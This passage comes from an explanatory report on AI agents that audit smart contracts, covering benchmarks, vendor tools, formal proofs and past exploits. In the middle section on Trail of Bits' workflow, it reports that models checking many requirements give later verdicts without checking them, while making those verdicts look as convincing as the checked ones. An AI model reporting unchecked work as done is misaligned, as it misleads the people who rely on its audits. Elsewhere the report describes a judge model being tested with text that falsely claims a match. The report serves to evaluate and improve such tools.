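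The study is small, as Mansouri acknowledges. One bug changes the Solidity score by about 4.5 percentage points, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. All eight audits were older, and Dedaub publishes many of its reports, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and newer models may have seen more. The auditors worked without AI, which Dedaub's auditors now use, so the study doesn't measure what a person and a model can find together.

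Mansouri concludes that agents can't yet replace an audit, because an auditor has to find as many serious bugs as possible in a particular project, while someone hunting for a reward needs to find only one in any project. Even the best pipeline missed about 40% of the Solidity bugs it was tested on. Mansouri's firm sells audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it also reported 16 serious bugs that its own staff had missed, which was against its interest.

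### Bugs that depend on a project's own rules

According to Mansouri, the medium-severity bugs that agents still miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and "the protocol's own specification". A critical bug often lets an outsider take money, which would be wrong in any project, but a medium-severity bug may be wrong only because the project promised different behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that older tools missed most bugs of this kind.

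Mansouri gives no count of the missed bugs by type, so this remains an auditor's impression. The agents may have had the projects' specifications and failed to compare them properly with the code, which would require a better checker. Or they may have had only the code, and perhaps no way of knowing the rule, in which case supplying the right document could solve the problem.

### EVMbench and its scoring

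OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a public benchmark that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from past audits. Its bugs come from 40 audits, mostly contests on Code4rena. A few come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. The benchmark had 120 high-severity bugs at its launch in February 2026, but OpenAI's page now lists 117, with no explanation for the change.

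In the detection test, an agent reviews a project's code without internet access. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench*, it looks only for flaws that could lose users' money, so the test excludes mismatches that couldn't cause such a loss. Code4rena projects often come with a description written for the contestants, which the agents may have been able to read. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention documentation, and the scores don't show whether it helped.

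Another model, GPT-5, compares the agent's report with the auditors' description of each bug and decides whether the agent found it. The main score is recall. OpenAI also adds up the prize money that the contests awarded for the bugs an agent finds. Findings that aren't in the answer key don't affect either score, because OpenAI has no reliable way to tell a false alarm from a bug that the auditors missed. Reporting every suspicion can therefore raise an agent's scores but can't lower them.

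The judge seems fairly reliable. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested it on auditors' reports that GPT-5 had edited. GPT-5 accepted all 120 findings that still described the right bug and wrongly accepted 3 of 120 that no longer did. It accepted 4 of 120 wrong findings when the researchers added a sentence claiming that the finding matched the answer key. Two newer models made one error in each of these last two tests. But an agent's own description of a bug may be harder to match to the answer key than an edited version of an auditor's report.

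In the first results, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most bugs, 45.6% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. A separate exploit mode tests whether agents can carry out attacks on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in that mode, according to OpenAI's current figures. OpenAI noticed that agents looking for bugs sometimes stopped after finding one, which is a serious fault in an auditor, though it would matter little to a bounty hunter.

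### A wider test of EVMbench

Peng and colleagues repeated the detection test in March 2026 with 26 combinations of model, settings and *scaffold*, the software that lets a model read files and run tools. Claude Opus 4.6 again found the most bugs, 57 of the 120 (47.5%). Most of the GPT setups found between 22% and 29% of the bugs.

The open-source scaffold OpenCode beat the model companies' own scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. More reasoning did not always help, since GPT-5.3-Codex found 33 bugs at low effort and 27 at high effort. The researchers ran most setups only once, so some of these small differences may be chance.

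One of the hardest bugs was in the Coinbase Smart Wallet, which can have several owners and exist on several blockchains. Some signed instructions worked on every chain, including one that removed an owner by their position in the wallet's list of owners. This list could differ between chains, so an instruction to remove the second owner might remove a different person on another chain.

Only Claude Opus 4.6 reported this bug. The code removes the second owner on a list, as it was written to do, so a reader can recognize the bug only after working out that the instruction is supposed to remove a particular owner. The developers fixed it by identifying owners by who they are rather than by their position on the list.

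All 26 setups missed both bugs in another project, Sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the feature behind one of these bugs and described it as secure. Every setup found the bug in a third project, Canto. Many of the other easy bugs were familiar faults, such as a missing permission check.

About 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025, so the models may have read the published audit reports in training. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, each involving a single flaw. They tested how well eight setups found the flaws, and the table compares one for each of five models. Some scores on the thefts exclude one or two cases that failed to run or could not be graded.

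| Model | EVMbench bugs found | Flaws behind later thefts found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |

If memory had greatly inflated the EVMbench scores, the models should have done worse on the new cases, but four of the five did better. That doesn't rule out memorisation, because the new cases may be easier. Attackers had already exploited each of these flaws, and six were obvious enough for all or nearly all of the setups to detect, though no setup detected four others.

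### Mistakes in EVMbench's answer key

The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the EVMbench audits dated after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorised. It concluded that at least four bugs listed as high-severity were not bugs. On this code, a checker would lose points for correctly finding nothing wrong and gain them for repeating the answer key's mistake.

One supposed bug involves a subtraction in a payment contract. According to the answer key, the result could drop below zero and wrap around to an enormous number, allowing someone to drain a deposit. Older versions of Solidity behaved this way, but since version 0.8 the language has cancelled such transactions by default, and this contract requires a later version.

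According to another entry, somebody could reuse a payment voucher on a different Tempo network, but OpenZeppelin points out that each voucher's signature already covers the network for which it is valid. In the third, a trader cancels the same order twice to get two refunds. However, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order that has none. According to the fourth, a function pays out several times before it updates the caller's balance, but the updates still take place, and the whole transaction fails if they exceed what the caller owns.

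These objections are persuasive because anyone can check them against the code. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI product, but that doesn't affect whether Solidity permits the subtraction. All four entries concern Tempo contracts, which did not come from Code4rena contests, so errors may be rarer in the rest of the benchmark, where contest judges had confirmed the findings. Some of the benchmark's least reliable answers therefore concern the Tempo contracts, which are among the few that models probably hadn't seen in training.

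Four wrong entries out of 120 could change a score by up to 3.3 percentage points. A change that size would barely affect the conclusion that agents missed about half the bugs, but it could change the order of Peng and colleagues' ranking, where many neighbouring setups were less than one percentage point apart.

### Specialised auditing agents

In April 2026, Nethermind, which sells an auditing agent called AuditAgent, reported that the agent found 67% of EVMbench's bugs, against 47% for Claude Opus. It also reported that a validation step cut false alarms from 3,230 to 798. If these counts come from the same run, AuditAgent found 80 of the listed bugs with a precision of 9%. The true precision could be higher, since some of the false alarms may be real but missing from EVMbench's list of high-severity bugs.

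All of these EVMbench scores predate the leading models of late 2026. Dedaub's median score on Solidity nearly doubled between June and the autumn, so the newest models would probably do much better on EVMbench too. They are also more likely to have trained on the benchmark's published answers.

Heimdallr, the system in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, can run on a much cheaper open model, GPT-oss-120B. The paper treats a project as a set of contracts, which leaves no obvious place for documentation. A program groups contracts whose functions call one another or use the same data, so that the model can audit them together. Another stage then checks each suspected bug against the project's other safeguards and a threat model, partly to remove findings that assume, for example, an attacker with a stolen private key. Mistaken trust assumptions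 had also spoiled 21 of SPECA's submissions to the Fusaka contest.

Heimdallr detected 92.45% of the bugs in its best result on past audit contests, at a cost of $2.31 per 10,000 lines of code. The paper ranks this result 19th when compared with 548 human participants. Heimdallr also reconstructed 17 of 20 thefts that took place after June 2025, so most of them should not be in the model's training data.

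The best contest result was better than is typical. On a broader range of real projects, Heimdallr's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 out of a possible 1. Three earlier AI tools did far worse when the same researchers ran them on 80 projects. They either detected almost nothing or had a false-alarm rate above 97%.

### Rules inferred from other contracts

An agent that has only the code still needs some idea of what the code should do. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicScan*, take that idea from other contracts, on the assumption that projects which have worked for years contain sensible rules. Their tool works as follows:

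1. It collects 43,749 long-established and heavily used contracts from Ethereum and sorts them into types, such as tokens and lending pools, mainly by their names.
2. A small model lists the checks that each public function makes before it acts, such as whether the caller has enough money. A program confirms that the number of listed checks matches the code.
3. For each function in the contract under review, the tool retrieves up to five functions that do a similar job. If most of them make the same check, that check becomes an expected rule.
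4. A larger model looks for expected rules that the function doesn't enforce and considers whether each omission is harmful or a reasonable design choice.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. One of its functions let borrowers give away some of their collateral without checking that the remainder still covered their debts. In a comparable contract, the function for withdrawing collateral does check this. The two functions have different purposes, but both reduce a borrower's collateral, so the same rule makes sense for both.

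The researchers tested LogicScan on exploited contracts, Code4rena projects and 200 leading contracts that they presumed to be free of such bugs. They also gave the contracts to GPT-5.2 without the inferred rules.

| Test set | Faulty functions | Found by LogicScan | LogicScan's false alarms | Found by GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited contracts | 70 | 66 | 19 | 43 | 192 |
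| Code4rena projects | 134 | 111 | 56 | 52 | 231 |
| Leading contracts | 0 (presumed) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 40 |

Across all three sets, LogicScan had 86.8% recall, 70.2% precision and an F1 score of 77.7%. The 85.2% in the paper's abstract is LogicScan's F1 score on the exploited contracts alone. The exact comparison with GPT-5.2 is uncertain because the paper's counts of found and missed bugs for that model on the Code4rena projects add up to 116 instead of 134. Still, the large difference in false alarms suggests that the inferred rules gave the model specific things to check, much as exact properties did for GPT-5.

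Performance on a new project would probably be worse. The paper's error rates imply that about a third of the functions in the exploited contracts and about 40% of those in the Code4rena projects were faulty, a far higher share than in most finished code. The bugs were also public before the models were released.

Another possible explanation for the low number of false alarms on leading contracts is that the tool compared some of the 200 partly with themselves. It collects heavily used contracts as examples, and Gao and colleagues don't describe removing the test contracts from the collection.

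### Common practice and stated intent

Of LogicScan's 75 false alarms, 38 came from contracts that differed from the majority without being wrong. In another 13, a different function had already made the check. Seven more involved protections built into Solidity, such as the one that cancels a subtraction if the result would be below zero. EVMbench's answer key also seems not to account for that protection.

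One of the 38 concerned ERC-721, the standard for unique tokens. An owner can name an operator, another account that may manage all of the owner's tokens. Most of the contracts LogicScan used for comparison stop owners from naming themselves, so LogicScan treated this as a rule and reported a contract that didn't follow it. The standard doesn't forbid owners from naming themselves, and doing so gives them no new powers. A tool that checked the contract against the written standard would have had no basis for reporting it.

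Common practice can contradict a specification. For example, many token contracts violate ERC-20 by refusing to transfer zero tokens. If most of the functions LogicScan retrieved did this, the violation would become the expected rule, and a contract that followed the standard would look suspicious.

The opposite error, missing a real bug, is at least as important for a project with unusual rules. Few contracts limit each user to 100 tokens a day, so comparison with other contracts would be unlikely to expose a withdrawal function that ignores such a limit. The rule may exist only in a comment, which LogicScan doesn't use. LogicScan also examines one function call at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over several calls, such as tiny rounding errors that an attacker can add up into a profit.

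When nobody has written a rule down, common practice can still be good evidence of what developers would have wanted. Euler's developers presumably never meant to let borrowers give away the collateral behind their loans, whether or not a document said so. Gao and colleagues therefore treat a missing check as a reason for a person to review the code, not as proof of a bug. That person may need to ask the developers, because common practice in other projects doesn't prove what they intended.

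## How audit firms use models on client code

When auditors can't tell whether a piece of code is deliberate, it's often quickest to ask the people who wrote it. Auditors on paid work can do this, unlike the agents in the repeated audits, and many now use models as well. Most of the evidence about this work comes from the firms that sell it. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts, describing a review of the Miden virtual machine by the security company Trail of Bits.

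### Six months of preparation for Miden

Miden is a system in which one computer, the *prover*, runs a program and produces a short mathematical proof of the result. Other computers check the proof instead of rerunning the program. In late 2025, Miden's developers asked Trail of Bits to review parts of the system, including a core library of cryptographic and arithmetic procedures.

The library uses Miden's own assembly language, which is hard to read because its instructions don't name their inputs. They take numbers from the top of a stack and put the results back there. This procedure tests whether a large number, stored as eight smaller ones, is zero (the explanations on the right are added):

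```
eq.0          is the top number zero?
repeat.7      do this seven times:
    swap        bring the next number to the top
    eq.0        is it zero?
    and         combine this answer with the earlier ones
end
```

A reader has to count to discover that the procedure takes eight numbers and returns one answer. The system was unfinished when Trail of Bits took the job, so the auditors had six months to prepare, and they had AI agents build four tools:

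- a language server, which shows each instruction's effect on the stack while someone reads the code
- a decompiler, which rewrites a procedure as ordinary-looking code with named inputs and outputs
- a static analyser, which searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it
- a model of Miden's executor, the part that runs programs, in the proof language Lean

The auditors decided what to build and how much to expect of it. For example, the two branches of a condition can leave different numbers of values on the stack, so no decompiler could translate every procedure correctly, and the auditors limited theirs to a subset of the language that it could handle. Claude planned and wrote the code, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random selection of procedures and compared the results with the originals, and each error became a permanent test.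 Building a working language server took a few days, but the decompiler took several months and more than 100 AI-written changes.

### Which findings compared code with a statement

Finding the most serious flaw that Dahlgren describes was closer to ordinary bug-finding. Miden programs can ask the prover for values that are easier to check than to compute. The code failed to check one of these values, so a dishonest prover could have forged digital signatures and stolen account holders' money.

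Code that accepts forged signatures breaks its specification, but a tool can search for unchecked values from the prover without reading the documentation, because they are dangerous in nearly any program of this kind. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a similar flaw that zkSecurity's AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, another such machine.

Some of the smaller findings did involve comparing code with a declaration. A Miden procedure can declare its inputs and outputs. huitseeker (2026), one of Miden's developers, ran the analyser on the core library and called the findings "small but real" in *PoC*. The zero test above had the wrong declaration, and another procedure's declaration left out part of what it took from the stack. Elsewhere, the code used numbers without checking that they fitted into 32 bits, which is a mismatch only if the documentation promised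 such a check.

These declarations have a fixed format, so an ordinary program could compare them with the code. Language models wrote that program but did not make the comparison, so the findings are weak evidence that models can check code against prose. A second Miden developer worried that guessing the types of inputs would cause false alarms. huitseeker replied that the tool counted inputs and outputs and did not use the guessed types.

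### What the Lean proofs cover

The work in Lean came closer to checking the code against its documentation. It produced 95 correctness proofs covering a large part of the core library. Miden's documentation describes each procedure's effect in some detail. For adding two 128-bit numbers, it gives the order of the values on the stack before and after, and a formula for the result. It also warns that the procedure assumes each number comes in 32-bit pieces, "but this is not checked".

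A correctness proof for such a procedure would show that it gives the documented result for every pair of numbers in the right form. Lean checks each step, so a mistake by the model that wrote the proof can't make a false theorem pass.

The proofs are about the Lean model of the executor, so they hold for Miden only where the two behave alike. They also cover only code that meets the conditions in the documentation. A theorem that assumes 32-bit pieces doesn't cover code that passes larger ones, and the analyser had found places where nothing enforced that limit. A machine like Miden also needs equations that stop a prover from proving a run that never happened, and a model of the executor doesn't cover those.

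An assumption hid a mismatch in another machine, SP1 Hypercube. Its developer, Succinct, and the security firm Nethermind had announced Lean proofs that 62 of its instructions followed RISC-V, a public standard for processors. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reports that one of them did not. The instruction adds two numbers to find the address of the next instruction, and the standard requires it to then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 didn't do this. If the sum was 1001, a processor following the standard would continue at address 1000, but SP1 would reject the run because 1001 isn't divisible by 4.

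The theorem about this instruction assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4. Setting the last bit to zero changes nothing in that case, so the proof was valid but did not cover the mismatch, which the standard's official tests exposed. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, because compilers almost never produce the addresses that trigger it.

Proofs can also become outdated when the code changes. The cryptography company Axiom describes a critical flaw introduced into part of the Starknet blockchain's software during a rewrite in June 2026, after an audit and after Lean proofs of some components. Axiom's AI auditor found the flaw shortly afterwards.

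Models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction accepted under Monad's design could pay its fees, and now thinks agents might do more than 95% of that work. People still have to compare the formal statements with the English ones. Succinct warns in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to read a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct had Claude lay out the formal and English versions side by side, and found comparing them much easier than checking the original arguments by hand.

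### A published workflow for comparing documents with code

Trail of Bits has also published a general workflow for finding mismatches. Trail of Bits' *Spec-to-Code Compliance* is an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the project's documents and splits them into requirements that an agent can check one at a time.
2. A separate agent takes each requirement, looks for the code that should enforce it and reads the functions around that code. It must record the lines it read and the searches it ran.
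3. If the agent reports a mismatch, two others try to refute it, one by rereading the code and one by rereading the document. The workflow drops the report if either succeeds.
4. The final report gives a verdict on each requirement. It also lists behaviour in the code that no document mentions.

Trail of Bits gives each requirement its own agent because a model that checks thirty in one session tends to check the first few properly and give verdicts on the rest without properly checking them. Those verdicts look as convincing as the others. It uses other agents to try to refute the findings because Claude tends to favour its own.

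The table applies the six verdicts to the rule that a user may withdraw at most 100 tokens a day. The examples are invented.

| Verdict | What the code or document might contain |
|---|---|
| Implemented | Every way of withdrawing enforces the daily limit |
| Partial | Ordinary withdrawals enforce it, but emergency withdrawals don't |
| Contradicted | The code sets the daily limit at 1,000 tokens |
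| Stronger than the specification | The code also allows only one withdrawal a day |
| Absent | The code has no daily limit |
| Undecidable | The document promises only a "reasonable" limit |

According to Trail of Bits, a partial match is usually the most serious finding, because the code follows the rule wherever anyone is likely to test it. An "absent" verdict is reliable only if the search was thorough, so the auditor has to read the record of that search. The auditor also decides whether a sentence is a requirement or only a plan for the future, and how much harm a mismatch could do. A small rounding error that slowly drains a fund matters more than code that meets a MUST clause in an unexpected way.

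In the one measurement included in the instructions, Claude started the workflow in every trial with the add-on installed and in none without it. The test did not measure the workflow's recall or precision.

The closest published evidence comes from RFCAudit, whose review step removed many false alarms and few real bugs, although the agent that reported the problems also reviewed them. Two independent reviewers could remove more false alarms, but also more real mismatches. If each wrongly rejected 10% of real mismatches, and their mistakes were unrelated, the workflow would lose 19%.

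### Reports that auditors and customers rejected

In *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025), the German security firm SRLabs is unusually open about its AI tools' failures. It estimated that about 80% of the tools' findings were false alarms, each of which took up an auditor's time. The tools found a handful of real issues that the auditors had overlooked, some of them serious, but no tool found most of the critical flaws that the auditors had found.

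SRLabs' tools did badly when one part of the code relied on a security assumption that another part broke. Sigma Prime's *AI as a force multiplier for security engineers* also lists trust assumptions and protocol invariants among the things AI does not yet fully understand. A model that misunderstands what a project relies on will struggle to recognise a violation, even if it reads each function correctly. However, SRLabs was writing in June 2025, and today's models are much stronger than the ones it used.

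Customers have less reason than sellers to overstate how well a tool works. MAGIC Grants, a nonprofit that supports cryptocurrency projects, tried an AI auditor called V12 on an Ethereum contract for the exchange Serai. Trail of Bits had already spent three engineer-weeks reviewing Serai's on-chain and off-chain Ethereum code, according to MAGIC Grants' *Serai Ethereum Smart Contract Audited by Trail of Bits* (2025). AI Productivity's *AI Auditor Scores 0 Real Findings on Ethereum Smart Contract Security Test* reports that the V12 run cost $5.66 and produced four findings. V12 withdrew two of them, and the other two were wrong.

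V12 reported a limit on the gas sent with payments as a critical flaw because it would make payments to some contracts fail. The limit was probably a deliberate safeguard, like the one in Solidity's `transfer` instruction, and removing it would have created a vulnerability.

Code that has passed a professional review should contain few serious flaws, so this was a hard test of precision. It didn't measure recall, because the code had no known flaws for V12 to find. The result therefore doesn't contradict *Introducing V12*, in which Zellic, the tool's maker, reports 39 findings from its own audits, contests and other projects.

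The maintainers of curl, a mature and heavily reviewed program for transferring data, had a similar experience with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos. CyberScoop reports that a scan of 178,000 lines produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, four of which turned out to be false alarms or to have no effect on security.

### Successes without a denominator

Trail of Bits' chief executive, Guido, wrote in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* in March 2026 that AI was the first to find about 20% of the bugs the company reported to clients, and that its auditors had gone from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200 for certain clients. An auditor confirms every bug before it goes into a report.

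Guido doesn't say how many AI findings the auditors rejected, so the 200 bugs could have come with 20 false alarms or 2,000. If each report took ten minutes to check, as in SPECA's contest entry, checking the 200 real ones alone would have taken about 33 hours.

The 20% figure also depends on whether the tools or the auditors search first, so two firms with equally good tools could report very different shares. At Trail of Bits, agents can search a whole project before an auditor confirms the results, so their share includes bugs that the auditor might have found later. SRLabs ran its flaw-finding tools only after the auditors had finished, so the tools' share could include only bugs that the auditors had missed.

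Firms also choose which engagements to write about, and Trail of Bits publishes only the audit reports its clients clear for release. A firm has little commercial reason to describe a week its auditors spent on false alarms. Even the people who receive the reports see only part of the process. In *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, a software maintainer praises the quality of the reports but notes not being able to see the scanner's raw output or any sorting done before the reports arrived.

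Some firms publish unflattering details. zkSecurity acknowledges that its AI auditors missed bugs that its staff found later. Ackee's *Wake Arena* reports 10 findings and two false alarms for one audit carried out entirely by its AI tool. The customer, LUKSO, helped check the findings, but it was also a partner in developing the tool. These accounts are much less informative than Dedaub's comparison, which also counted what the agents missed.

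### Questions for the client

Firms' accounts describe auditors talking with developers, a part of the work that controlled tests leave out. During a review for Matter Labs, a blockchain software company, analysts from Veridise (2026) kept in regular contact with the developers, partly for "rapid clarification of design intent". An auditor can ask developers which components the project trusts, or which of two readings of a sentence they meant. One such answer could have prevented most of SPECA's rejected submissions.

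The client can also decide whether the code or the document needs correcting. Another audit of Miden software, by OpenZeppelin (2026), lists a missing check as "Safe but Undocumented". It also reports that the documentation for one procedure names the wrong value as the one that prevents someone from reusing an approved transaction. The usual fix for findings like these is to change the documentation, but only after someone has confirmed that the code does what the developers intended.

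## Exploited contracts and what had been written about them

Programmers sometimes document a behaviour that they wrongly think is safe, which is more dangerous than the opposite case, labelled "Safe but Undocumented" by OpenZeppelin. Balancer, an exchange that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains, lost more than $100 million to such a flaw in November 2025. A comment in its code had described the behaviour for years. Less had been written about the flaws behind other large losses, so it helps to ask of each whether anyone had written down the behaviour that failed, and whether comparing that text with the code would have exposed the flaw.

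### Balancer's comment about rounding

Balancer keeps tokens in shared pools, and users swap one token for another at a price calculated from the pool's contents. When a user asks for an exact amount of one token, the code works out how much of the other to charge. The pools that lost money held tokens with known exchange rates. Their code first multiplied the requested amount by the exchange rate and rounded the result down, so it charged for slightly less than it paid out.

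The rounding error is usually too small to matter. At a rate of 1.05, a request for 1,000,001 units becomes 1,050,001.05, and dropping the 0.05 makes almost no difference. But a request for 10 units becomes 10.5, and dropping the 0.5 removes almost 5% of the amount. The attackers created conditions in which the error was large, then repeated it until the total was significant.

AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which draws on Balancer's full postmortem, puts the theft at $121.1 million. The $45.7 million in the title includes $19.3 million in pools that Balancer paused in time. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) gives a total of more than $125 million because it includes losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code.

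According to the comment directly above the line that drops the fraction, the correct direction of rounding varies, but the code rounds every amount the same way "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". The comment also includes a note in brackets that rounding errors occur only if a pool replaces the function that supplies the scaling factor, the number by which the code multiplies each amount.

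That condition soon stopped holding. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, traced the change through the project's history. The scaling factor originally adjusted only for the number of decimal places each token uses, but from July 2021 Balancer added new types of pool whose factor also included an exchange rate. Brener and colleagues attribute the bracketed note to an earlier version of the comment, but Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) and BlockSec both quote it as part of the vulnerable code.

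The line below the comment rounds exactly as the comment describes, so comparing the two would have revealed no mismatch. The mistake was predicting that the effect would be minimal. The bracketed note would have been more useful to a checker, because following it to the newer pools would have shown that rounding errors were now possible. Somebody would still have had to work out how much money could be lost.

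The code would have plainly contradicted a stricter text. A common rule in this field is that rounding must favour the pool over the user. OpenZeppelin had applied this rule to an earlier generation of Balancer's contracts and listed "Rounding errors are not always in favor of the pool" as a low-severity finding. Balancer's *Rounding*, which documents the version after the exploited one, now states the rule for each operation: amounts users receive are rounded down, and amounts they pay are rounded up. The theft did not affect that version.

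### Four years of reviews

Trail of Bits had also reported the flaw itself, a rounding problem, in an October 2021 review of one of the new pool types. It rated the severity "undetermined" because it could not tell whether the flaw was exploitable in those pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) confirms that the attackers used the same vulnerability against a different type of pool.

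| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin reviews pools in which the comment's condition still holds |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits finds similar rounding problems and writes a guide to rounding for Balancer |
| July–September 2021 | Balancer adds pools whose scaling factor includes an exchange rate |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin reviews changes to the older pools only |
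| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reports the rounding flaw in one new pool type |
| 2022 | Certora proves two properties of the stable pools |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits reviews the pools later attacked, but not their mathematical library |
| 3 November 2025 | Attackers exploit the flaw |

The 2022 review excluded the library, but that may not fully explain why it missed the problem. Certora and Brener et al. locate the flaw in the scaling function, which prepares numbers for the library's formulas. A reviewer could have seen the rounding there but would have needed the formulas to judge its effect.

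Balancer would therefore have learned nothing new from an AI checker that reported the rounding in 2022. The hard part was estimating the damage, and a comment calling the effect minimal could have led a model to dismiss the problem. Bayer and colleagues found that models checking their C programs often failed in this way, identifying a real fault and then explaining it away.

Certora's two proofs of 2022 show how a correct proof can leave a gap. One established that users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the recorded total, and the other that nobody can create shares without adding assets. Neither property restricts what a single swap may cost. With hindsight, Certora names two that would have caught the flaw:

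- Swapping a token for another and back again never leaves the user with more than they started with.
- No operation by a user lowers the value of one share in the pool.

Either would fit in a prompt to a language model. They might not have been enough for a proof tool, because Certora had simplified the pool's formulas to make its proofs manageable. It acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. Trail of Bits recommends writing down every rounding invariant, with an argument for why it holds. It warns that the general rule about favouring the pool doesn't cover everything that can happen over a series of operations.

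### An overflow check that let overflows through

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025. Verichains' early analysis put the loss at $260 million. According to BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026), this was the largest theft of 2025 from a financial service built on smart contracts. Sui's validators froze about $162 million of the stolen money before it could leave the network, according to crypto.news.

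In its incident report, Cetus traces the theft to an incorrect overflow check in an open-source library. The faulty function, `checked_shlw`, takes a number stored in 256 binary digits and moves the digits 64 places to the left, which multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. If the number is too large, its leading digits are lost. According to Verichains' *Cetus Protocol $260M Exploit*, the function is meant to detect when this would happen.

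An invented decimal version shows the mistake. It stores numbers in eight digits and moves them two places to the left:

```
function checked_shift(n):
    limit = 99,000,000          (should be 1,000,000)
    if n > limit:               (should be n >= limit)
        report an overflow
    else:
        return n with two zeros added
```

The number 5,000,000 needs nine digits after the move, so the function should report an overflow. But the number is below the mistaken limit, so the function accepts it and returns only the last eight digits, which are all zeros.

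The correct limit in the real function was 2¹⁹², and ChainCatcher shows that Cetus's patch introduced it. The old limit was 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², close to the largest number that fits in 256 bits, so the check caught only about one in 18 quintillion of the numbers that would overflow.

This code contradicts its stated purpose, even if that purpose was stated only by the word "checked" and an overflow warning that the function could return. A reader could see the fault without a white paper or knowledge of Cetus's business. A test with the number 2¹⁹² would have exposed it, and a model might have found it if asked whether the function reports every overflow.

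It is less certain that a model reading the whole project would have considered the question. Wu and colleagues suspected that reassuring function names had led GPT-4o to accept code that didn't meet a standard, and the word "checked" could have had the same effect. GPT-5 missed several overflows in Bartoletti and colleagues' payment splitter and made arithmetic errors with very large numbers. Cetus's contracts were also written in Move, which Dedaub's agents handled less well than Solidity.

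Earlier auditors had found a different arithmetic bug in Cetus's code. Crypto.news reports that Cetus insisted the theft had "nothing to do" with that bug. This doesn't show whether the auditors examined the shift function and missed the fault or never examined the library. Someone reviewing only the exchange's own contracts would have seen calls to a checked operation and had little reason to look further.

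### Moonwell's price for cbETH

Moonwell lends tokens to people who deposit other tokens as security. It uses *price feeds*, contracts that supply market prices, to check whether each loan still has enough security. On 15 February 2026, a change to these feeds took effect, and Moonwell began valuing cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase, at $1.12 when it was trading at around $2,200.

Deposits of cbETH suddenly appeared almost worthless, so outsiders could repay small parts of borrowers' loans and take their deposits. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH this way, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, and Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in loans that the remaining deposits did not cover. MEXC reports that Moonwell put borrowers' net loss at about $2.68 million in its recovery plan, and The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that 181 borrowers were affected. The plan covers the period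 from 14 February, a day before the change took effect.

One cbETH was worth slightly more than one ether, so 1.12 is a plausible price in ether. The system apparently treated it as a price in dollars, without first multiplying it by the dollar price of ether.

Rekt's *Moonwell* describes the purpose of MIP-X43, the proposal behind the change, as routine. The proposal would switch Moonwell's main markets on two blockchains to new contracts that wrap existing price feeds, to let Moonwell keep some of the profit that traders make from price updates. If the proposal described the change only in those terms, a reviewer comparing it with the code would have found the promised contracts in place. The reviewer would have had to get the rule that mattered, that each market needs a price in dollars, from elsewhere in Moonwell's code or documentation.

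A test could have caught the wrong price without relying on any written description, by comparing every price before and after the change and stopping if any moved by more than a few per cent. Moonwell had good reason to run such a test, since another wrong price had cost it almost $3.7 million in November 2025. Protos counts three such failures in six months, with more than $7 million in unpaid loans.

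The case attracted attention because the record of the code change lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. A human contributor submitted the change, which then went through Moonwell's governance process, in which token holders vote. A security auditor first blamed the model but later softened the criticism, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The auditor accepted that an experienced developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project's checks.

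Claude was credited with helping to write the code, so the credit isn't evidence of how well a model would have reviewed it. A separate model told to confirm that every feed returned dollars might have caught the error, but a reviewer given only the proposal and the change might have made the same assumption as the writer.

### Truebit's unpublished source code

On 8 January 2026, attackers took 8,535 ether from a contract belonging to Truebit, a project that offers computation and verification services on Ethereum. Rekt's *Truebit* values the loss at $26.2 million, while The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) gives $26.6 million for the same amount of ether, probably because the two articles used different exchange rates. Truebit confirmed a security incident that day but gave no cause, so the explanation of how the attack worked comes from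 security firms.

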